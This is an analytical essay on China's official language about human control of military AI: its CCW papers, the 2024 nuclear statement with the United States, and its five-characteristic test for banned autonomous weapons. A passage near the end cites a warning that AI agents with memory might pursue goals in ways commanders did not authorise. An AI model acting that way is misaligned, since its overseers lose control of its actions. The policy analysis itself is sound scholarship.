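The same shift occurs in Chinese. 人类 ("human") can apply to both nouns in 人类判断和控制 ("human judgment and control"), but it applies only to the judgment in 控制和人类判断 ("control and human judgment"). The control in the second phrase could therefore come from a software limit or a geographical fence. Britain defended this result, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a lawful attack may need.

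These exchanges fit the coalition account only loosely. Canada, from the American-led group, preferred the older order but could accept the new one. In a second United Nations transcript, Switzerland and Austria called the chair's revised draft the minimum they could accept, while South Korea was ready to accept it unchanged. The chair moved the paragraphs on the human role to an informal evening meeting. The expert group then adopted its final report by consensus, as the chair of a later United Nations preparatory meeting noted, so China did not block it.

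### Is it Beijing's phrase?

China criticized the phrase "meaningful human control" in its best-known statement on it, the *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016). China asked states to define the human role strictly and added that "vague concepts" such as "human judgement" and "meaningful human control" could not replace such a definition. It objected to the wording more than to the underlying concern. In the same paper, China doubted that autonomous weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, denied that they could make proportionate decisions, and supported a binding protocol on their use.

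China's April 2018 paper used the phrase "rather general", which is milder than "vague". But Lawfare noted that the paper no longer included support for a protocol and characterised autonomous weapons very narrowly.

China may have demanded this precision because it wanted a rule that officers could apply, and the Tsinghua group later showed that Chinese experts could draft a usable one-sentence definition. Or China may have used the demand to postpone a rule, since a state that insists on agreed definitions first can always ask for another one. China dropped its support for a protocol, which favours the second explanation but doesn't prove it. In September 2026, Panama's delegate answered that human control was neither new nor vague after more than ten years of discussion.

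Later Chinese papers use other language. China (2022) asks for necessary human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life cycle. This requirement is looser than it may sound if "interaction" has the broad meaning given in the Tsinghua glossary, under which an operator interacts with a drone just by receiving a message that it has destroyed its target. China's *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW's annual meeting calls for military AI that is "people centered", complies with international law and keeps collateral casualties to a minimum. It does not mention human control of weapons. The "control capacities" it encourages states to improve concern how they manage their conventional arms.

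At the third international summit on military AI, in A Coruña, Spain, the Chinese diplomat Li Chijiang said that relevant weapon systems should "always remain under human control". Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* quotes this from the Foreign Ministry's summary, which does not use the word "meaningful".

In *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako adds the word "meaningful" when he describes China's position. He writes that China "has held to a clear line" that autonomous weapons must stay under Meaningful Human Control (his capitals), which he defines as sufficient human oversight, judgment and accountability over critical functions. The Chinese wording he quotes is "always under human control" and "appropriate" human involvement, without "meaningful". He also argues that China's policy leaves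 ample room for weapons with a human on the loop. But readers who adopt his label could believe that China has accepted a standard that it told the CCW was too vague to use.

In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch treats "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human judgment and control" as alternatives and considers the description of control more important than the term. That is reasonable when a draft goes on to list what control requires. Human Rights Watch was asking the chair to restore one such requirement, that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for its use. Li's sentence has no such list. "Always" makes it stricter than the CNAS components about how long control must last, but it doesn't specify what the operator must know, so the new operator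 who pressed "yes" three times in four seconds could satisfy it.

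## "Controllable" and "under human control" in official statements

Chinese officials rely on two expressions when they talk about military AI. One is the phrase that Li Chijiang used in A Coruña, "under human control" (处于人类控制之下). The other is 可控, "controllable", usually in the set phrase 安全、可靠、可控, "safe, reliable and controllable". The two differ in meaning because 可控 requires only that people be able to control a system, so a weapon can be controllable even when nobody is controlling it.

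### A property and an activity

可控 ("controllable") combines 可, which works like the English "-able" when placed before a verb, with 控, short for 控制 ("to control"). Adding 性 makes the noun 可控性 ("controllability"). A drone can be controllable even when nobody is controlling it, for example if it is flying while its operator is asleep.

Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, defines "controllable" exactly. A system is controllable if some input could bring it from any starting state to any other in a finite time. Chinese textbooks call this property 能控性 or 可控性. The definition doesn't require anyone to supply the input, and a finite time may still be too long to be useful.

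Officials also use 可控 more loosely. When a Chinese bank regulator describes risks as 可控, the regulator means that losses should stay within bounds, which does not require a human operator. A translator would normally write "manageable" here.

CISS's 2024 glossary equates controllability, a property of AI systems, with human control, an activity. Its entry on controllability gives "human control" as another name for the term, as does the glossary's Chinese version (又称为"人类控制"). The entry requires human judgment in developing, deploying and using AI systems. It also requires that people be able to effectively direct, supervise, evaluate, intervene in, suspend or terminate what the systems do. The systems must meet ethical, legal and safety standards, with accountability arrangements that make humans ultimately responsible.

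The entry belongs to a group on "trustworthy AI", next to transparency, explainability, traceability, reliability and predictability. Its Chinese footnote cites China's 2021 paper on military AI, a 2022 paper on general AI ethics, and a guide to technical standards for AI ethics. The definition therefore has to cover civilian systems such as customer-service chatbots as well as weapons, which may be why it contains nothing about how much time a person needs.

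Suppose a drone classifies a lorry as a missile launcher, sends its operator a picture and fires six seconds later unless the operator presses a stop button. The picture takes one second to arrive. The operator needs five seconds to see that the lorry is carrying drainpipes, not launch tubes, and one more to press the button. The stop command then takes one second to travel back, so it reaches the drone eight seconds after the picture was sent and two seconds after the drone has fired.

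The stop button works. Engineers pressed it a thousand times on the test range, and the drone stopped every time because they knew in advance that they would press it. Nobody controlled this attack, even though the drone is as controllable in battle as it was on the range.

The drone meets the glossary's definition if "effectively" (有效地) requires only that the drone obey a stop command. It does not if people must be able to use the command in realistic conditions, because the operator has no time to evaluate the attack before it is too late to terminate it. The second reading better explains why the list includes "evaluate", but the entry sets no test that would oblige a manufacturer to adopt that reading.

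The designers could solve the problem without changing the button. A ten-second delay would be enough for one drone, though not for five that report together. They could also reverse the default so that the drone holds fire unless the operator approves, which would put the operator in the loop.

An ordinary artillery shell is the opposite case. It isn't controllable after firing, because nobody can suspend or redirect it in flight. But a gunner exercises a good deal of control over the attack by watching an enemy battery for an hour, checking that no civilians are nearby and then choosing to fire.

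The Chinese glossary comes closer to describing control as an activity in its entry on meaningful human control. The entry is headed 有目的的人类控制, "purposeful human control", rather than the more common 有意义的 ("meaningful"). It also requires people to give 最后确认, "final confirmation", at critical points, where the English version has only "confirmed". The drone with the six-second delay does not meet this definition, because it attacks without human confirmation. On the looser reading of "effectively", it is still under "human control", the term Chinese officials use without a modifier.

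### The official wording since 2021

The earliest of the official formulas on military AI appears in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). Its English text requires that relevant weapon systems "must be under human control" and that countries make "efforts" to let people suspend them at any moment. Because the second requirement, unlike the first, is only to make an effort, a government whose drones cannot receive a stop command when jammed could still truthfully say it had met it.

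Both clauses are in a paragraph on technological security, next to a demand to protect data. A separate paragraph on research and development covers final human responsibility and operator training. This arrangement suggests that China saw control largely as something for engineers to build in.

The same paragraph asks countries to improve the "manageability" of AI. The Chinese term is almost certainly 可控性, since the English version of China's 2022 working paper, as CISS quotes it, uses "manageable" for 可控. By 2025 the ministry's translators were using "controllable". Someone who read only the English could conclude that China had hardened its position, but probably only the translation changed.

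Five later texts show how the formula developed. Xi Jinping announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (全球人工智能治理倡议) in October 2023, and Defence Ministry spokesman Wu Qian used its language that November in an answer on *PLA Daily*'s website. In April 2025 China published its submission to the United Nations in Chinese and English, with the English version titled *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security by the Application* (2025). The white paper on arms control, available in English from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, came out in November 2025, and the Defence Ministry issued a bilingual statement in March 2026.

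| Text | Wording on control | What people must control | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position paper, 2021 | "must be under human control" | Relevant weapon systems | "at any time", as an effort |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | 始终处于人类控制之下, "under human control throughout" | AI in general | Not mentioned |
| Defence Ministry, November 2023 | 永远处于人类控制之下, "forever under human control" | Relevant weapon systems | Not mentioned |
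| UN submission, April 2025 | 由人控制, "people control"; in English, "must be under human control" | Relevant weapon systems | Not mentioned |
| White paper, November 2025 | "under human control to prevent unauthorized actions" | "All relevant weapons systems" | Not mentioned |
| Defence Ministry, March 2026 | 由人主导, "people lead"; the English adds "under human control" | Military AI; in the English, also all relevant weapon systems | Not mentioned |

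The power to stop a weapon is the most concrete element of the 2021 formula, and it is missing from all the later formulas in the table. The 2022 working paper still includes it, as a condition for acceptable autonomous weapons. China has probably not withdrawn it, because the UN submission and the white paper both refer to the 2021 paper with approval. But the recent texts alone express a weaker commitment.

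The 2023 initiative calls on 研发主体, the organisations that develop AI, to keep AI under human control and to build technology that others can review, supervise and trace. Its sentence on military AI, in a different paragraph, calls only for countries, especially major ones, to take a "prudent and responsible" (慎重负责) attitude. The call for human control is therefore not a pledge about weapons, since a company could follow it without affecting how an army uses the company's drones.

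Wu Qian applied the phrase to weapons a month later. A reporter asked him about media reports that China and the United States might agree to limit the military use of unsupervised AI, and he replied that China was willing to seek consensus with others on rules to avoid misuse of the weapons and keep them under human control forever. He used the adverb 永远 ("forever"), whereas the initiative used 始终 ("from beginning to end"), though English translators can use "always" for both. 始终 suits a single mission or a weapon's working life, while 永远 also excludes giving up control later, when the machines have improved. Neither word specifies how closely people must supervise the weapons.

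The Chinese and English versions of the 2025 UN submission differ, and neither is stronger throughout. In the Chinese 由人控制, people do the controlling, and 人 suggests actual persons more readily than 人类, "humankind". The English describes only the condition the weapons must be in, but it uses "must", while the Chinese is a request that states "ensure" (确保) control. In both versions, "always" applies to human responsibility and no longer to human control. A state could therefore accept responsibility for everything its drones did, including while nobody was supervising them.

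The white paper adds "all", but this has little effect while nobody has defined "relevant". The same passage names drone swarms, intelligent weapon platforms and "AI-assisted systems" as the developments that worry other countries. A swarm is clearly a weapon system, but a program that sorts satellite images and recommends lorries to bomb may not be, so the control clause might not cover the software that did most to choose the target.

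The more important addition is the purpose, "to prevent unauthorized actions". It fits the Party's concern with weapons that act without orders, and it would also cover a hacker who takes over a drone. It doesn't cover a mistaken strike that headquarters authorised, so by that standard a drone that destroys the wrong lorry as ordered would still count as under control.

The working paper that China submitted to the CCW in the same month does not use the phrase, but the omission may mean little because most of the paper is about landmines and the treaty's membership.

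In 2026 the wording varied with the speaker. Li Chijiang's "always remain under human control" restored the adverb "always". The Defence Ministry's March statement used the weaker verb "lead" in Chinese and included the extra clause about weapon systems in English. Its heading also called for people to 防止失控, "prevent loss of control", which the English version renders as avoiding "technological runaway". The Chinese is broader than "runaway", which refers only to the technology. 失控 is the ordinary opposite of 可控 and can describe a skidding car, a riot or a war, so the heading could also cover a machine that works as designed while the officers who rely on it lose control of events.

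### The decision to use nuclear weapons

China and the United States have agreed on wording that specifies which nuclear decision should stay under human control. When Xi Jinping and President Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the American account quoted in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The Chinese government's summary made the same point. The leaders also discussed the need to consider risks more carefully when developing military AI.

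Chinese experts have since described the agreement in broader terms. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection of essays from the Tsinghua centre, Sun Chenghao writes that the leaders agreed to always keep nuclear weapons under human control. Qi Haotian, who misdates the meeting to December, also refers to control over the weapons. Both versions omit the word "decision". Control over a nuclear weapon could include how crews store it, who can arm it and what guides it to the target, none of which the leaders mentioned.

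US policy covers more than the joint statement. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the US to keeping a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. This includes critical steps from a first warning to the end of an attack.

| Step | What software might do | Joint statement of 2024 | US policy of 2022 |
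|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Detect a missile launch | Not covered | Human in the loop, if critical |
| Analysis | Estimate whether the attack is real | Not covered | Human in the loop, if critical |
| Advice | Rank the possible responses | Not covered | Human in the loop, if critical |
| Decision to use | Give the order itself | Human control | Decision by the president |
| Transmission | Pass the order to the crews | Not covered | Human in the loop, if critical |
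| Delivery | Steer the weapon to its target | Not covered | Unclear after launch |
| Decision to stop | End the use of nuclear weapons | Not covered | Decision by the president |

The missing steps matter because a leader can fully control the decision and still depend on software for everything they know about an attack. Suppose a warning system reports 200 incoming missiles with 94 per cent confidence, leaving the leader seven minutes to decide. The leader asks questions, hesitates and orders retaliation. This would meet the joint statement's requirement that a human make the decision, even if the sensor had detected reflections rather than missiles.

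Something similar happened in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction. He made that judgment well before any decision to launch, and the 2024 statement does not rule out automating that stage.

Qi similarly argues that the strategic problem goes beyond "controlling the button". In his account, AI enters large systems of people and machines at many points. It can shorten the time for a decision, and it can mislead leaders if its data are poor or an enemy has tampered with them. It might also help a stronger country find and destroy the other side's nuclear forces. A country that expected this could feel it had to use its weapons before losing them, which would give its leaders a reason to decide faster. Su and Yuan (2023) had taken a similarly wide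 view in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, which covers force structure as well as command and decision-making.

Nuclear delivery systems are the clearest case of weapons that can be under human control without being controllable. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, so it fails the glossary's requirement that people be able to suspend or terminate what a system does. The joint statement would still permit the missile, and also an uncrewed nuclear-armed aircraft that chose its own route, provided that a human had decided to use the weapon.

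### After the Beijing summit

Xi and President Trump met in Beijing in May 2026. According to Xiao and colleagues, the two leaders had constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue about it. Their governments had already held one round of such talks, in Geneva in May 2024.

The summit very probably produced no public statement repeating or extending the nuclear principle. The Tsinghua collection, published the following month, reports the agreement to talk but cites Biden and Xi for the nuclear principle. The Arms Control Association's list of national commitments was last reviewed in July 2026. Its entry for China contains the 2024 statement and the general sentence about weapons from the 2025 white paper, but nothing from the Beijing summit. The association also found that the major nuclear powers were not holding active discussions on how to apply or enforce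 the principle. It is unclear whether the new dialogue has taken up the principle since then.

Although the statement has not been repeated, the principle has outlasted the change of American president. In May 2026 the Trump administration told the other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. This commitment covers only American weapons, and China has made no comparable promise about warning or analysis.

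As next steps, Sun proposes that China and the United States persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle and then take it to the United Nations. This would add less than it seems to, because those three countries have already made their own statements. In August 2022, Britain and France joined the United States in a commitment that also covers informing and executing decisions. Russia reported in 2026 that human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in its nuclear forces. A common text would still help remove differences between these promises.

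Sun's proposal to divide nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps, and look for risks in each, would do more to fill the gaps in the 2024 wording. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic and thinks both sides should consider the possible benefits of using AI there. One such benefit would be a program that spots a false alarm faster than a tired officer. The governments would then have to agree on red lines, for example that no warning may reach a leader until a person has checked it against a second sensor. Sun doubts they can make much progress soon, because nuclear forces are secret, neither side trusts the other, and promises about software are hard to verify.

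### Why agreement was easier than on conventional weapons

The two governments gave up very little by making the nuclear promise. Neither had any declared plan to let a machine order a nuclear attack, and both already reserved that decision for their highest leaders. For the Party, a nuclear launch that nobody ordered would be the worst possible failure of its command over the armed forces, and an American president has just as much reason to fear one. China also promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so its forces are supposed to survive an attack and then respond, which makes it easier to allow a few minutes for human deliberation.

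A rule about conventional weapons would interfere with things both armed forces want to do, such as sending drones into areas where jamming cuts their links. A commander may face hundreds of decisions to fire in an hour. No leader has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, so requiring a human to make that decision takes no operators away from other work.

The wording was also easier to agree on because Biden and Xi did not have to define an autonomous weapon, settle whether a supervisor counts as being in control, or decide how much an operator must know. Delegates in Geneva have argued about these questions for more than a decade under a consensus rule. The two leaders needed only each other's consent, and they created no inspections to check whether either side kept its word.

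In January 2021, an American government commission on AI recommended that nuclear powers affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. China joined such a statement nearly four years later, in Lima, on narrower terms than the Western powers had adopted. Two months earlier, a summit on military AI in South Korea had produced a document that stressed human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it, but China did not. Chinese officials may have objected to other parts of the document rather than to those words. The only text the United States and China share is limited to the decision to use nuclear weapons.

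Sun also wants to extend the principle to other "strategic systems with high deterrence potential", but concedes that the two sides would first have to discuss what that means. A conventional missile that can reach an enemy's nuclear bases or a cyberattack on its warning satellites might qualify. He suggests that unofficial experts start work on the definition.

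## China's line between acceptable and unacceptable autonomous weapons

In general statements, Chinese officials call for human control but don't identify any weapon that would fail this requirement. China came closest to separating acceptable from unacceptable weapons in two papers for the CCW's expert group. In the first, from April 2018, it listed five characteristics that define a lethal autonomous weapon. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) uses nearly the same five to describe weapons that states should ban, and adds a separate test for weapons they may keep.

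Under the 2018 definition, a weapon that lacked any one of the characteristics was not a lethal autonomous weapon, so states had no reason to discuss it in the talks. Under the 2022 scheme, the same weapon can still be an autonomous weapon that states should regulate. China had widened the range of weapons it was willing to discuss but hardly changed its description of the unacceptable ones.

*China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum post, reproduces the 2018 wording from an article by Ingvild Bode and Guangyu Qiao-Franco. The UN issued the 2022 paper in English only. China (2022), an earlier version circulated in July, is labelled "Unofficial Translation", so the drafters probably worked in Chinese. The Chinese words in the table are the ordinary equivalents of the English headings.

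| Characteristic | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality (致命性) | Enough payload, or explosive charge, to be lethal | Enough lethal payload "and means" |
| Autonomy (自主性) | No human intervention or control during the entire task | The same |
| Impossibility of termination (不可终止性) | No way of "terminating the device" after activation | No way "to terminate the operation" once it has started |
| Indiscriminateness (滥杀性) | "Indiscriminate effects": it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets | "Indiscriminate killing", explained in the same way |
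| Evolution (进化性) | It learns by itself from its environment and grows beyond human expectations | The same |

### The five characteristics

**Lethality** depends on what the weapon carries. A drone with a warhead is lethal, but one with only a camera is not, even if its software picks targets for artillery. China added the words "and means" in 2022, possibly to cover machines that kill without an explosive charge, for example with a gun. Neither version mentions the weapon's intended target, so a munition built to hit radars counts as lethal because its warhead can also kill the radar's crew.

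**Autonomy** is the "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a ...", so whether a weapon meets this definition depends partly on when the task begins. Suppose an officer orders a drone to hunt for missile launchers along 20 kilometres of coast. If giving the order is part of the task, a person has intervened, and no weapon that a person launches could be autonomous. The 2022 paper describes autonomous weapons as carrying out missions "assigned by human beings", which suggests that the task starts after the order. The characteristic is still hard to meet, because the definition covers the "entire process". An operator who redirects the drone once in a six-hour flight has intervened, even if nobody was watching when it fired.

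**Impossibility of termination** is also an absolute. Judged by its design, a drone that obeys a stop command whenever its radio link is clear lacks this characteristic, because it can be terminated in some circumstances. In a battle with constant jamming, there may be no way to stop it. China doesn't specify whether to judge the design or the circumstances of use. It also doesn't say whether termination requires a human decision or whether a built-in limit is enough, such as a munition's automatic shutdown after two hours.

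**Indiscriminateness** sounds stronger in Chinese. 滥杀 is familiar from the phrase 滥杀无辜, "to slaughter the innocent", and suggests killing without restraint. The CCW's Chinese title uses 滥杀滥伤 for "indiscriminate", so the change from "effects" to "killing" between 2018 and 2022 may be only a translator's choice.

China's explanation of "indiscriminate" is much narrower than the legal definition. Under international humanitarian law, an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not or cannot direct it at a specific military objective, or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. A drone that mistakes a third of lorries for launchers may well be unlawful to use in a crowded town. But it would not fit China's explanation, because its software tries to distinguish between targets and so does not kill "regardless of" them.

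Additional Protocol I already prohibits the use of any weapon that kills regardless of targets. China is a party to the protocol, so it already may not use a weapon with all five characteristics. A new treaty could go further by forbidding states to develop or own such weapons. In April 2018, however, Chinese delegates stressed that the ban they wanted was "limited to use only", according to campaigners cited in CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). The 2022 paper refers more broadly to prohibiting the weapons.

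**Evolution** requires the weapon to learn from its surroundings after deployment, and the results to exceed human expectations. The Chinese term, 进化, is the word for biological evolution and implies progress to a higher form. Most image-recognition software doesn't meet this criterion, because engineers train it beforehand and then freeze it. Such software may make bizarre mistakes in snow, but these don't count as evolution because it hasn't learned from the snow. Armies have a good reason to freeze software, since earlier tests are little guide to how a program will behave after it has rewritten itself.

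The paper doesn't identify whose expectations count, and a designer may expect behaviour that would surprise the operator. China partly acknowledged this difficulty when it encouraged "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution".

This characteristic has become more plausible since 2018. A delegate from INHR, an organisation that runs expert dialogues on military AI, warned about AI agents with memory whose behaviour may change over time, according to a transcript of the 31 August session in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A commander might remain nominally in control while the system pursued the goal in ways he had not intended or authorised. Such an agent could come close to what China calls evolution without modifying its underlying model.

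### "Include but not limited to"

China writes that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons "should include but not limited to" these five. The list is therefore open, but it's unclear what effect adding another characteristic would have.

If a weapon must have all five listed characteristics to be unacceptable, adding a sixth, such as "able to copy itself", would make the unacceptable class smaller, whereas it would make the class larger if any one characteristic were enough. But lethality can't be enough by itself, because that would make every armed autonomous weapon unacceptable and leave the acceptable class empty.

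One could also treat the characteristics as warning signs to weigh together. A weapon with four of them might then be unacceptable if it was bad enough in those four respects. The phrase allows this reading, but the paper doesn't explain how to weigh the characteristics.

Most commentators read the list as meaning that a weapon must have all five characteristics to count as unacceptable. They cite the next paragraph, where China writes that weapons "with all of the five characteristics" clearly have "anti-human characteristics" and carry significant humanitarian risks. China then suggests that states could work towards a treaty to prohibit "such weapons systems", modelled on the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers.

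"Such" refers to weapons with all five characteristics, so the cumulative reading is correct for the treaty that China proposed. It is slightly less certain as a reading of "unacceptable", because the sentence makes the five characteristics sufficient for a ban without ruling out that four might sometimes be enough, and "clearly" allows for less clear cases. Still, if China had wanted to ban weapons with four characteristics, it could easily have written that.

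### The test for acceptable weapons

Acceptable weapons may have "a high degree of autonomy, but are always under human control". China explains what this means through three conditions:

- People can use the weapon in a "secure, credible, reliable and manageable manner".
- People can suspend it at any time.
- It complies with the basic principles of humanitarian law, such as distinction, proportionality and precaution.

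None of these conditions requires a person to approve each strike, so a weapon with a human on the loop can meet them. But a human must be able to suspend the weapon, whereas the 2021 position paper called only for efforts to ensure this. A drone that loses contact with its operator fails this condition until contact is restored, unless it holds fire in the meantime.

The legal condition is harder to reconcile with the 2016 paper, in which China said such weapons could not make proportionate decisions. If China still holds that view, a highly autonomous weapon can comply with proportionality only when a person makes the judgment, late enough to know who is near the target. China may have meant the remark to apply only to weapons with no human involvement. The 2022 paper neither repeats nor withdraws the remark.

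China divides the kill chain into observation, orientation, decision and action. To justify allowing the acceptable class, it argues that autonomy at "certain links" of this chain does not necessarily cause indiscriminate effects, so a general prohibition could deprive countries of legitimate means of defence.

The argument is sound but limited. Software could search the coast, recognise a launcher and steer the warhead, while an officer decided whether to attack. Other governments draw a similar distinction. France's delegate told the expert group in August 2026 that a system with autonomy in only one part of targeting or firing does not meet the group's description of an autonomous weapon.

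But the argument doesn't support autonomy at every link, and the links depend on each other. If the software mistakes a timber lorry for a launcher, the officer's decision will rest on that error, however carefully it is made. China is also inconsistent about where the chain begins. It gives reconnaissance drones as an example of autonomy outside the killing chain, but two paragraphs later it lists observation as one of the chain's links. A drone that selects which lorries to report to headquarters is carrying out observation, and its selections affect who is killed.

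### Weapons in neither class

Under China's distinction, a weapon is banned only if people have no control during the entire task, and acceptable only if they have control throughout. Many weapons fit neither category because people control them for only part of a task. An example is a drone that an operator supervises for 50 minutes of an hour-long flight and that hunts for targets unsupervised for the other ten.

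The other characteristics also leave gaps. A lethal weapon can have or lack each of the remaining four, which makes 16 combinations. Under the cumulative reading, only one is banned. The test for acceptable weapons excludes any weapon that escapes human control, cannot be stopped or kills indiscriminately, which leaves two combinations that differ only in whether the weapon evolves. The other 13 are in neither class. A weapon that outgrows human expectations is probably not "reliable", in which case the number is 14. Real weapons are not spread evenly over these combinations, so the count shows only that the two tests are far from being opposites.

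China nevertheless proposes sorting autonomous weapons into "two categories", as if every weapon would belong to one or the other. A reader can close the gap in either direction:

- Every weapon that isn't banned is acceptable. In that case a drone needs no stop command, and the conditions for acceptable weapons have no effect on what states may own.
- Every weapon that fails the conditions for acceptable weapons is unacceptable. States should then ban any lethal autonomous weapon that people can't suspend at any time, and the five characteristics merely describe the worst case.

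Gerald Mako comes close to the permissive reading in his Lieber Institute article, where he writes that a weapon that lacks even one of the five characteristics can incorporate autonomy so long as there is "appropriate" human involvement. The wording supports the strict reading at least as well, since China wrote "always". But the strict reading would make the list of five nearly pointless, and governments don't usually negotiate over a list they think has no use.

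### Six weapons, two tests

The table applies both tests to six weapons, using the cumulative reading. All of them are lethal, so each starts with one characteristic.

| Weapon | No human intervention | Cannot be stopped | Indiscriminate | Evolves | Total out of five | Passes the acceptable test? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition with an abort command | No | No | No | No | 1 | Yes, while the link works | Acceptable |
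| The same munition without one | Yes | Yes | No | No | 3 | No | Neither |
| Supervised air-defence gun | No | No | No | No | 1 | Yes, if the crew can react in time | Acceptable |
| Drone swarm with a recall command | Unclear | No | No | No | 1 or 2 | Only while the command can reach every drone | Acceptable or neither |
| Simple contact mine at sea | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 4 | No | Neither |
| Learning weapon that people can stop | Unclear | No | No | Yes | 2 or 3 | Doubtful | Probably neither |

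None of the six is banned. Without its abort command, the loitering munition would no longer be in the acceptable class, but it would still lack two of the characteristics needed for a ban. This case is realistic because China's Harpy munitions search for targets without an operator.

The abort command is also a weaker safeguard than the table suggests if nobody is watching. Brazil's delegate pointed out in August 2026 that some loitering munitions may search for hours or days, during which conditions on the ground can change completely. Brazil wanted a weapon to count as autonomous unless people had chosen the time and circumstances of the attack as well as the target. China's test has no such condition, so a munition would pass if an operator could stop it, even if the operator had last checked the area a day earlier.

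In the same paper, China asks the expert group to distinguish defensive autonomous weapons from offensive ones, so it probably had weapons like the air-defence gun in mind as acceptable. The gun's crew can switch it off, but if it misidentifies an airliner as a fast missile, they may have only seconds to notice the error.

A recall command satisfies the condition that people can suspend the weapon, even though it stops the whole swarm at once. It isn't clear whether the swarm also has the characteristic of autonomy, because the power to recall it could count as human control even if nobody uses it. Wang Jun and Yan Zhensheng's swarm, which keeps attacking when links break, would no longer qualify as acceptable once the recall command couldn't reach it.

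Naval mines come closest to meeting the ban's criteria. A contact mine explodes whether a tanker or a destroyer hits it, nobody controls it once it is laid, and a simple one has no off switch. It falls outside the ban only because it can't learn. More modern mines, which detect the engine noise of particular ships or can be shut down by a signal, meet fewer of the criteria.

Whether a mine is an autonomous weapon is debatable. UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page from the UN disarmament office, includes land mines among weapons with autonomous functions because they operate autonomously once someone activates them. China would probably reply that mines are automatic, not autonomous. Its 2022 paper asks the expert group to separate the two categories, and its delegate argued in 2026 that long-established technologies and weapons already covered by international law don't belong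 in these talks. That is a fair legal answer, because other treaties deal with mines, but it doesn't explain why a test meant to identify the most dangerous AI weapons should fit mines, which date from the nineteenth century, better than any of the drones.

On the cumulative reading, which bans a weapon only if it has all five characteristics, a designer could easily avoid the ban. A worse version of the learning weapon might select its own targets without any human involvement, kill people regardless of who they are and learn to attack in ways that nobody foresaw. If nobody could stop it, it would have all five characteristics. With a working stop button it would have only four and would no longer be banned, though it would still be unlawful and still fail the test for acceptable weapons.

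### Is the line too narrow?

Critics object that China has offered to give up only weapons it never wanted, since hardly any weapon an army would want has all five characteristics. A machine that killed indiscriminately would kill the soldiers who deployed it. If nobody could stop it, it would keep fighting after a ceasefire, and if its abilities grew beyond all expectations, officers could not plan how to use it. The PLA has another reason to avoid such a weapon, because the Party insists that the armed forces follow its orders.

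Qiao-Franco and Bode argue that China's definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons sets an extremely high threshold. Mako calls China's position comfortable and low-risk, and adds that it leaves out many capabilities that China is developing. The timing of a Chinese drone contest also encouraged suspicion. CNAS noted that China's air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on 13 April 2018, the same day Chinese delegates announced their wish to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The two announcements were consistent under China's definition, because a swarm can fly and fight without human help and still distinguish between targets, respond to a recall command and run on software that does not change during use.

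Chinese delegates told Qiao-Franco and Bode in interviews that they did not regard the definition as narrow. Their view is easier to understand if "lethal autonomous weapons" refers to future machines beyond human control, because the five characteristics then seem to describe those machines rather than exclude anything. China's 2016 paper observed that most states denied that lethal autonomous weapons existed. The delegates could also point out that the list is open and, since 2022, that weapons outside the ban must meet separate conditions.

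Other states have also proposed narrow bans. In June 2022 seven states suggested prohibiting weapons "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". Article 36 replied that this formula draws no useful boundary and called it "a political and intellectual dead end". Armies have no use for weapons outside their chain of command, so banning them would restrict little. Still, the seven states' ban could cover some weapons that China's would not, because China's applies only to weapons that are also indiscriminate and evolve.

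China's comparison with blinding lasers favours the critics. States banned those weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely, so the ban was preventive, as China's would be. But Norinco, a Chinese state arms company, was already offering a blinding laser called the ZM-87 at arms fairs that year, whereas nobody is known to be selling a weapon with all five characteristics.

The critics are right about the ban. The delegates' answer works only for the scheme as a whole, and only if the conditions for acceptable weapons are binding. Binding conditions would require states to fit an abort command to every loitering munition that selects its own target, or retire it, which is more than American policy requires. However, China's paper lets each country decide on its "own specific measures and implementation mechanism" for acceptable weapons. The proposed treaty would therefore cover only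 weapons that hardly anyone wants, and governments would police themselves on the ones that armies are buying.

A Chinese answer about a specific weapon, such as the munition without an abort command, would settle the dispute. If China said that armies must not field it, the delegates would be right that the line is not narrow. If China said that it was a matter for national regulation, "always under human control" would mean very little.

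### Chinese submissions in 2025 and 2026

China has not withdrawn the five characteristics, but the main Chinese texts of 2025 don't repeat them. Mako found the threshold unchanged in China's contributions through the expert group's 2025 sessions, and found no new Chinese working papers by early 2026.

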